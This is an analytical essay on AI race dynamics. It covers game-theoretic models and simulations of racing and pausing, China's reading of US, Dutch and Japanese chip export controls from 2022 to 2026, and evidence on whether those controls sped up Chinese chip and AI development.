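Neither model has a full outsider, because both have only two players. Roussel and colleagues leave larger games to future work but expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. They base this on a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. In that model, any number of competitors choose how careful to be, and each can improve its chance of winning by being less careful, which pushes the others to do the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues,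 that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more developers, more of it goes to speed. But having many competitors is different from having two that have made a pact and a third that must decide how to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are less worried about the laggard. Their model has two companies, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each company chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Development is free, and a company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

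Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In "racing", both companies go at full speed forever. In "pacing", when safety knowledge isn't too far behind, the leader slows or stops at some point while the follower catches up at full speed. Both then advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Which pattern is stable depends on how dangerous racing is, which they represent with a single disaster rate, λ.

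- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and the companies can't sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either pattern is stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In an example with λ at 0.9 and a follower that never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and slightly more, 0.3448, if it races, so slowing down is a mistake. The leader's best choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

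The follower races under both patterns. This is harmless while it is behind, because in this model the danger depends only on the most capable system. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, anyone who deploys a system they don't understand can cause the disaster. Much of the disagreement about racing outsiders comes from this difference. A state that repeats what the leaders did two years earlier adds little risk if the main danger is a frontier system that escapes human control, but it may add a great deal if the danger is careless use of powerful tools.

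### What people do in simulated races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested such behaviour on 338 people recruited online. Players raced in pairs, each playing a company, and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. Choosing Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus of 100 points, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing all their earnings. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

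The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60 percent, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict the choice either. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that players copied each other's unsafe choices. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

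The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that players cut corners because a rival is reckless than because they are losing. It also included no arrangement that a player could be left out of, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it.

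In Intelligence Rising, a richer simulation, teams role-play governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players, split into two state teams (usually the United States and China) and two company teams. Each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects on a map of possible AI advances. Teams could keep these choices secret. A facilitator decided what happened next, and a dice roll often settled whether the most advanced AI was safe. At least 39 of the games included experts in AI or its governance.

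In the games, companies usually ended up racing each other, and the teams split into national blocs. Teams often broke agreements in secret, and several often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. When a race produced a clear leader, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Most of the formal models leave out this response and allow a loser only to speed up, slow down or give up. The best outcomes came when the players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

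How often something happened in these games doesn't show how likely it is in the real world. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so any race was partly due to the rules. The three facilitators had helped create the game, decided the results of players' actions, and later supplied the findings from memory. Written reports existed for only 17 of the 43 games. Few of the players had to answer to voters, generals or a finance ministry.

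The games also provide little evidence about third states, because they included hardly any. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that early versions had teams that did no advanced AI research and had no authority over those who did. These teams had few options and rarely changed the outcome. That may be realistic, but a game built around frontier research would give them little to do either way.

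### Can a laggard race at all?

One could conclude that most excluded states can't race, however they feel about being left out. The United States and China have so much of the world's computing power that, for almost any other government, the effort needed to match them would far outweigh any prize it could hope to win. In the contest example, a state in that position should give up. If so, the leading states needn't worry much about provoking anyone except each other.

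But a lagging state can copy a model if its weights are public, and may be able to steal them if they are secret. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising. Stafford and colleagues point out that a thief who steals the design of a physical weapon still has to build it, whereas stolen cyberweapon code is already the weapon. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

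In the contest example, copying that halves the cost of effort has the same effect as doubling the prize. With S at 8 and V at 10, the outsider's best effort rises from 0.94 to 4.65. The example probably overstates the effect of copying, because a copied model doesn't put a state ahead of the developer it copied, and running the model for many users takes chips that export controls can block. But copying can turn a distant laggard into a fairly capable one, the kind that gambles in Stafford and colleagues' model.

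A lagging state can also race for particular military uses of AI instead of the frontier. Stafford and colleagues list uses that include hacking, autonomous drones, logistics, intelligence analysis and disinformation. A state that wants better drones than its neighbour has to match only the neighbour's effort, which may be modest, rather than the American AI industry's. Lagging states can also take risks that leading states avoid. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automating decisions about nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

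The claim that laggards can't race is therefore convincing if racing means trying to build the most capable model first, since only a few states could seriously attempt that. But laggards can still race by taking less care. A government can cut short the testing of a drone, or let software decide when to fire a missile, without having trained a frontier model.

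## How has China read the chip controls of the United States and its allies?

China is the excluded state that most resembles the capable laggard in the models above, so how hostile it believes the chip controls to be matters a good deal. The United States gives military reasons for them, but statements by some American officials support China's view that the controls exist to hold it back.

### The American rules of October 2022

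Three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, described American aims unusually directly. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies. He now wanted it to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and memory chips, which store data. He added that the controls on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could also harm adversaries.

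A government that wants its own industry to have the largest possible lead benefits from anything that slows the Chinese chip industry, whoever the customers are. It would have little reason to care about the size of that lead if it wanted only to keep chips from the Chinese armed forces.

The Commerce Department issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. Its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave mainly military reasons, saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous weapons. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said his "north star" was keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security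 services. But his colleague Thea Rozman Kendler also mentioned China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

The rules reached well beyond the military. They required a licence to send American equipment to any factory in China that made chips above a certain level, such as memory chips with features of 18 nanometres or less. The bureau would presume against granting a licence if the factory had a Chinese owner, but would decide case by case if it belonged to a foreign multinational. Two factories making the same memory chip could therefore get different answers. Kot's account of China's merging of civilian and military industry explains why American officials thought ownership mattered, but a Chinese chipmaker with no military customers had no obvious way to earn better treatment.

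At a public briefing on 13 October, the bureau itself said that the new controls reflected Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, according to *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a note from the American law firm Arnold & Porter. The export office of Berkeley Lab, a U.S. national laboratory, read the rules in much the same way. Its compliance summary for staff, *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, described them as "aimed at the Chinese semiconductor, advanced computing, and supercomputer industries".

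China first responded to the controls within a day, when foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing them to preserve its technological hegemony. In December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules let a member restrict exports to protect its "essential security interests", so the complaint depended partly on whether the United States was really protecting its security. Soon afterward, a Dutch member of parliament asked whether the Netherlands should expect a similar complaint, and the Dutch government replied that it had taken note of China's case.

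### How The Hague and Tokyo described their rules

In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment. TechHQ's *Chip war* reports that neither ally revealed what it would do until March.

The Dutch acted first, on 8 March, when their trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the government would require licences for some advanced chipmaking equipment, including ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government's letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), does not mention China. It gives three aims for Dutch controls on chip technology: to prevent unwanted uses such as military ones, to avoid unwanted long-term dependence on others, and to keep Dutch technological leadership. Only the first aim concerns military use. The third resembles Sullivan's "lead",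 although Schreinemacher did not say whom the Netherlands wanted to stay ahead of.

Derk Jan Eppink, a member of parliament, asked the foreign trade minister, Schreinemacher, why she had left China out. *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023) records her answer that Dutch export policy is "country-neutral" and that officials judge every application by the product, its possible uses, the end user and the country of destination. The Dutch list of controlled goods is therefore the same for every country, but officials can reach different licensing decisions for different countries. Her ministry repeated the phrase "country-neutral" when it published the order in June (Dutch government, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023), and the government used it again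 when it extended the controls in 2024.

Japan announced on 31 March 2023 that it would control exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and Beijing protested the same day. When a reporter asked for a response, the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied that Japan was following the United States (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023). He said the measure covered exports to all regions, so "we do not have any particular country in mind". He also stressed that it was not a ban, since Japan would approve exports that carried no risk of military use. But as Arab News Japan reported, the plan did not require approval for each sale to the United States and some other countries.

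These statements describe the legal texts correctly but are poor evidence of the rules' purpose. The US restrictions named China, and BBC's *US-China chip war* notes that Washington had asked both allies to adopt similar ones. An outsider can't tell from neutral wording whether a government sees risks in several countries or hopes to avoid retaliation and a trade complaint.

Chinese leaders don't seem to have been persuaded by it. On 6 March 2023, two days before the Dutch letter, President Xi Jinping told political advisers in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out all-round containment and suppression of China. He was speaking of Western policy in general rather than of chips. Beijing replied to Japan's plan by warning against moves that "politicise, instrumentalise and weaponise" trade (Hasegawa and Hiyama, 2023, *Japan unveils export control plans for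 chip equipment*). China also warned the Dutch. That warning made a newspaper headline on 20 March, and a parliamentary committee asked the minister to respond, which she did in a further letter in April (Dutch government, 2023, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*).

### What China withheld in return

In July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making some chips and other electronics, would need a licence. The commerce ministry said the measure was meant to protect national security and interests, was not aimed at any particular country, and was not a ban. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, had said nearly the same about Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment three months earlier. Many people in the West took the Chinese measure as retaliation for the chip controls, which implies that a government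 may target a country while denying it. China could reasonably think Japan and the Netherlands had done the same.

A Dutch government document lists together the American controls of October 2022, the Japanese controls of May 2023, and the Chinese controls on gallium, germanium, graphite and drones from later in 2023. The order is consistent with Chinese retaliation but doesn't prove it.

Washington meanwhile tightened its own rules twice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, described its objectives as "focused" and as concerned with China's military modernisation. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made products. The day after Washington announced the second rule,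 Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, this time naming the country.

The rare earth controls are weaker evidence of how China read the chip rules, because Beijing was evidently using them at least partly to bargain. It imposed the first controls in April 2025 in reply to tariffs. In October 2025, days after Washington extended its blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, Beijing extended its controls to foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This was a claim over other countries' products much like the American foreign direct product rule. China then suspended its October measures, and in return the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the American rule on affiliates for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless it chose to extend the pause.

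### When Washington sold chips again

In 2025 the Trump administration blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for certain stronger chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Officials would consider applications to sell them to China case by case, instead of presuming a refusal as before.

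The conditions printed in the Federal Register include controls on military uses and users. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers so that no restricted party can use the chips remotely. Other conditions have no direct connection with the military. The sales must not take factory capacity away from American customers, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what American customers receive. American customers can also buy newer chips that the rule does not open to China.

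Renewed sales make it harder to believe that Washington wants to stop Chinese AI altogether, because a government with that aim would not license powerful chips for Chinese companies. They also weaken the military argument, since American officials have to explain why a chip that was too dangerous to sell in 2025 had become acceptable by January 2026. They could answer that the frontier had moved on and that the buyer checks limit military use. But the rule's ratio does little to keep chips out of weapons laboratories, while it does protect American buyers from shortages and keep China behind, as Sullivan wanted. The January rule looks more like a policy of selling to China while staying well ahead of it than like a blockade or a purely military measure.

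For a Chinese company, changes in US policy matter as much as the motive behind it, because the company can't reliably plan a data centre around a licence that depends on which side prevails in a policy dispute in Washington.

### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (15 November 2026) announced a Commerce Department rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. The rule's stated purpose was to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls.

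The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's operations per second with the precision of the numbers it handles. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the threshold equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires new licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a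 high risk that chips will be diverted to China.

In the full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials wrote that the restrictions would "undermine the ability" of these companies to train advanced models. They justified this by saying that such models might, for example, help a military or an intelligence service design weapons of mass destruction, break into computer networks or spread disinformation. They exempted recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers and posts for social media users, because these do not pose the same threat.

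The exemption shows that officials are trying to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones. Apart from it, the licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses, not on what it uses that power for. A Chinese drug company that rented 400 advanced chips in Malaysia to train a model of proteins would fall under the requirement, though the bureau will review applications case by case and could grant the licence. Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes". Their clients include companies that lose business to such rules, but their description is close to what Beijing says.

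The bureau also claimed that its rules had forbidden these rentals since October 2023, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. A Chinese company that had followed the published advice now learned that its suppliers might have been breaking the law since 2023.

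### What Chinese officials and scholars said about it

China's foreign and commerce ministries both responded on 17 November. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law to other countries' dealings with each other. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry used similar language and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but hoped for consultation.

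Both ministries said the rule broke an understanding between the two countries' leaders. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi received Trump in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* noted that the two countries' tariff truce was due to expire in January. Beijing therefore had a bargaining reason to protest loudly, whatever it believed.

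Chinese scholars can say things that a spokesman can't. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University called American policy "technological containment", but he attributed it to domestic political pressure and struggles between departments, and thought Washington had issued the rule hastily. Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper and chooses which experts to quote, so his view can't be taken as representative of Chinese opinion. Still, it differs from what Jervis expected, which was that outsiders would see more central planning in a foreign government than there is.

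Some American evidence supports Chen's account. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, which WilmerHale's lawyers take as a sign of a split within the government. VOA reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to a scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had been the industry's best-known opponent of the controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, welcomed the rule partly because it protected America's leadership in the race for superintelligence. His statement doesn't establish what the drafters wanted, but Beijing can point to it as another American statement about protecting a lead.

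### Security, safety and the charge of a blockade

Chinese officials have long objected that Washington stretches "national security" to cover commercial rivalry. This objection extends easily to AI safety, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In October 2023, the day after Washington announced tighter chip controls, Beijing published its Global AI Governance Initiative. The document calls for AI to be safe and controllable, and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' AI development. On this view, warnings about dangerous AI can serve as an excuse to cut off other countries' access to the technology.

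The dangers listed in the November 2026 rule include some that AI safety researchers worry about, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. A general AI safety measure would also have to address American models that pose these dangers. This rule restricts companies by where they are headquartered and sets no limit on what an American company may train. Beijing's charge of pretext therefore looks strong against anyone who defends the chip controls in the name of AI safety. It is weaker against the bureau, which presented the rule as a national security measure and has mostly spoken of military and intelligence uses, because governments don't usually regard their own country's capabilities as the threat.

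### How accurate is the Chinese reading?

American officials argue that the controls are narrow and concern military power. The 2022 rules covered the most advanced chips and left Chinese factories free to make older kinds, which are enough for most cars and household appliances. Officials have since allowed sales of some powerful chips for civilian use and exempted recommender systems. They argue that a model that can help design weapons is a military matter, whoever trains it.

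This defends the breadth of the rules, but it also supports much of what Beijing alleges. If any advanced model is a potential weapon, a government worried only about weapons will try to hold back all of China's frontier AI industry. The documents show that American officials did this deliberately. They wanted the largest possible lead in chips, presumed against any Chinese-owned advanced factory, and set out to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. Beijing is right that the controls are aimed at China and that their civilian effects are not merely accidental.

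Beijing's claim that the controls are meant to stop China's technological development altogether is weaker. A policy with that aim would not have left older chips unrestricted or reopened sales of better ones. Wanting a lead doesn't prove hostility either, since a government that fears a rival will also want one. In a security dilemma, a fearful government would write the same documents as a hostile one, so reading them more closely won't settle the argument over motive.

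The allies' motives are even harder to establish. China had good reason to think that Japan and the Netherlands had acted at American request and with China in mind, whatever their ministers said. It had less evidence that they shared Sullivan's aim. Schreinemacher wanted to preserve the Dutch lead in chipmaking machines, which is a lead over American and Japanese manufacturers as well as Chinese ones.

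## Did the chip controls speed up China's own AI and chip programmes?

Many American analysts think the controls led China to build its own chips sooner than it otherwise would have. Even if Chinese leaders believe that Washington wants to hold their country back, that belief alone doesn't show that they changed their plans.

The controls sped up China's programmes only if China spent more, replaced foreign products sooner or took more risks than it would have without them. Growth since October 2022 isn't enough to show this, because Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for decades. It also matters what grew, because China could make many more chips and still fall behind in frontier AI. Neither outcome would show how much AI its armed forces use.

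### Why many analysts say yes

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes the fullest case that the controls sped up China's programmes, and it focuses mainly on the companies that buy chips. For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, and they resisted because foreign chips worked better. After 2022, companies that depended on foreign chips could lose them at short notice, which gave them their own reason to buy Chinese ones.

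The clearest change is in chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS, Chinese firms supplied only about 10 to 15 percent of the Chinese market before the allies tightened their controls on equipment, despite state support since 2014. Their share reached 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, above an official target of 30 percent. China fell far short of its target for chips in general, most of which it could still buy. It had planned to make 70 percent of its own chips by the end of 2025 and managed about 30 percent. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the controls made a difference, although official targets are a poor guide to what would have happened without the controls.

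CSIS thinks the equipment gains probably came mostly from machines for older kinds of chip, which the 2022 rules still let Chinese factories make. Many of these factories could presumably still have bought foreign machines, so fear of the next round of controls explains their choice of Chinese machines better than an actual shortage does.

Government instructions are further evidence of this. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and Beijing has reportedly directed companies to buy Chinese chips and machines that are less advanced than foreign ones. Buying worse products while better ones are still on sale suggests that the fear is real.

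CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that Beijing used to put most of its money into factories, because it assumed Western technology would remain available, and now spends heavily on research as well. This change in what it funds is harder to attribute to an earlier plan than a rise in spending would be. But CSIS gives no yearly figures for research spending, so the size of the change is unclear.

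### Plans older than the controls

China began its largest programme of support for chipmakers in 2014 and 2015. CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion in public money so far, nearly three times the $52.7 billion that the main American chip law authorised in 2022. The estimate covers the whole period since 2014, so it doesn't show whether Beijing spent more after the October 2022 controls than it had already planned to.

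Another CSIS figure is weak evidence that the controls did early damage. CSIS says China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 following the controls. But Washington didn't announce them until 7 October, so most of that year's fall must have had other causes.

It is also unclear when the controls began to have an effect. The United States cut off Huawei, China's largest maker of telecom equipment, in May 2019, and the company began replacing American technology then. By 2024 one of its smartphones, the Pura 70, had 33 components from China and 5 from elsewhere. American restrictions were already having an effect in 2021, so comparing China in that year with China in 2023 does not show what changed after restrictions began.

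In 2007, Washington restricted certain exports that might help the Chinese military. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) describes a study by Liu and colleagues, which found that Chinese companies exposed to that rule raised their research spending by roughly 50 percent and patented more. Part of the trend before 2022 may therefore have been a response to earlier American controls. This makes it more plausible that controls in general speed China up, but harder to attribute what came after to the October 2022 rules.

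The same thing has happened outside China. Albertson and colleagues also cite research on China's 2010 restrictions on rare earth exports, which led to a surge of innovation in foreign industries that depended on those metals. If a cut-off has this effect on companies in many countries, China's response needn't reflect anything unique to its government.

### How much of the AI chip market is now Chinese?

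Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in an interview that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips before the controls (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). A steep fall in market share helped his case against the controls. Other estimates also show a large fall, but they differ on its size.

ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*, a Russian trade report, gives estimates of the market by value from the investment research firm Bernstein. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) gives a count of chips from the Chinese news site Guancha and a forecast for high-end chips from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*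 (2026) gives a more recent count from the research firm IDC.

| Original source | Period | What it measures | Nvidia | Chinese makers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 2025 | Sales in money | 40% | About 58% | ServerNews |
| Guancha | 2025 | Number of chips | 55% | About 41% | Tom's Hardware |
| TrendForce | 2025 | High-end chips | Not given | 45% | Tom's Hardware |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Number of chips | 34% | At least 47% | The Standard |
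| TrendForce | 2026 (forecast) | High-end chips | Not given | Nearly 90% | Tom's Hardware |

These figures can't be read as a single series. Bernstein puts Huawei's and Nvidia's 2025 AI chip sales at about $8.2 billion each, while Guancha puts Huawei's shipments at 812,000 chips and Nvidia's at 2.2 million. If both were right, Huawei would have charged about $10,000 a chip and Nvidia about $3,700, which is hard to believe because Nvidia has the better product. The two sources probably counted different things. TrendForce's forecast is also shaky, since in December 2025 the firm expected Chinese makers to take only about half of the high-end market in 2026.

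Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market can rise simply because foreign suppliers sell less. IDC's growth rates imply that Chinese buyers received about 1.9 million AI chips in the first half of 2025 and 2.0 million in the first half of 2026, an increase of about 5 percent. Nvidia's shipments fell from about 1.2 million to 678,000, and its share fell from about 64 percent to 34 percent. If Nvidia had still shipped 1.2 million and the other makers had grown as they did, its share would have dropped to about 48 percent. So about half of the fall in its share reflects other makers' growth, and the rest reflects Nvidia's lost sales. Even that half may overstate the Chinese makers' progress, because some of their new customers would have bought from Nvidia if they could.

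A chip also counts as Chinese in these figures if a Chinese company sells it, wherever it was made. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC, Taiwan's leading chip manufacturer, to make about 2 million components for its Ascend 910 AI processors. IDC did not say whether its Nvidia figure includes smuggled chips. That could matter, because Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was zero, yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips for that half-year.

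### What happened to the companies Washington blacklisted

Market figures have no comparison group, so economists have tried to create one by studying the Entity List, a U.S. blacklist of foreign organisations. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on the list, and the government usually refuses it. The economists measure how a company changed after Washington listed it, then subtract the change at similar unlisted companies over the same period.

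*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applies this method to supplier records. *Technological Decoupling?*, by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues at the World Bank (2024), applies it to patents. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, apply it to company accounts. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares restricted fields of technology with unrestricted ones instead of comparing companies.

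| Study | Who was affected | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | 92 listed Chinese entities matched to U.S. suppliers; data to September 2023 | Chinese companies with U.S. suppliers, not or not yet listed | 49 to 60% more new Chinese suppliers; Chinese share of suppliers up by about a third |
| Cao and colleagues | Companies listed in 2013–2019, from 182 listed companies with patents | Unlisted companies in the same sector with similar patent records | 9.9% fewer patents; 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality |
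| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed companies; data for 2012–2024 | Similar companies, not or not yet listed | Revenue down 58%, employment 33%, assets 36% |
| *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* | Fields under U.S. technology restrictions | Fields without them | U.S. patent applications in China down 12 to 40% |

Crosignani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. The total number of suppliers per listed company hardly changed, so the new Chinese suppliers roughly made up for the lost American ones. Listed companies also seem to have bought more from America's allies, since revenues rose by about 14 to 17 percent at their existing suppliers in places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea. But the study counts business relationships, not the goods traded, so it doesn't show whether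 the new suppliers' products were as good as the ones they replaced.

Albertson and colleagues found large losses but no significant change in solvency, and they conclude that listing shrinks companies without generally bankrupting them. It is hard to be sure of this because they could include only listed companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which leaves out any that collapsed quickly. They also acknowledge that a company might have moved business into a new, unlisted firm, which would make its recorded revenue fall by more than its real activity.

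Researchers disagree about whether companies invent more or less after being listed. Cao and colleagues found that the drop in patents came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing research partners hurt them. But Albertson and colleagues cite four recent papers that found more research or patents after listing. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention. Chinese patent applications abroad also fell in the restricted fields, perhaps because companies that expected to sell less in America had less reason to protect their inventions overseas, even if they were inventing just as much.

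Studies agree more about the blacklisted companies' suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in fields whose inventions the blacklisted companies' fields draw on. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) also found that the sanctions hurt their targets and the targets' customers, while suppliers became more productive and more original. This is consistent with blacklisted companies turning to Chinese suppliers and giving them a market they had lacked.

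More invention doesn't necessarily mean better technology. *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, from Stanford's SCCEI, summarises an earlier version of the work by Han and colleagues. It reports that as the two countries' technologies separated, Chinese companies tended to patent more at first but were less productive two to three years later. Han and colleagues attribute the lower productivity to the cost of "reinventing the wheel".

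None of these studies can show whether the controls sped up China's progress as a whole. Each compares one part of China's economy with another, so any national response that reaches both parts cancels out. Suppose Beijing responds to the controls with subsidies that lead every company to patent 20 percent more, while being blacklisted cuts a company's patents by 10 percent. Blacklisted companies then patent 8 percent more than they would have without the controls (1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08), but the comparison with unlisted companies shows only the 10 percent loss.

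Blacklists also affect companies that are not on them. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers who lost one Chinese customer to a blacklist also ended 50 to 75 percent more of their relationships with unlisted Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods. Comparing blacklisted companies with unlisted ones may therefore understate the damage to the blacklisted ones. Most of the listings in these studies also came before the country-wide controls of October 2022.

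### More chips, but faster frontier AI?

Even if the controls increased China's supply of domestic chips, they also made the best chips harder to get. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's 950PR AI processor without the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML sells. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), far fewer chips per wafer work at SMIC than at TSMC. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of these processors in 2026, probably fewer than customers want.

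The 950PR is also better at running finished models than at training new ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, designed its V4 model of April 2026 to run well on Huawei's chips, and the large Chinese cloud companies offered the model within hours. But training determines how quickly the most advanced models improve. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still dominated training in July 2026, even though Chinese companies' share of the domestic AI chip market had passed 50 percent. The growth in Chinese chips has therefore probably done more for the use of AI in China than for the development of its most advanced models.

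Chinese models caught up for a time despite the controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 roughly matched leading American models with fewer resources, and some observers took this as a sign that scarcity had made Chinese engineers more inventive. They may be partly right, but the gap might have closed even sooner with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. CSIS itself believes that the controls slowed China's use of large models in the short run.

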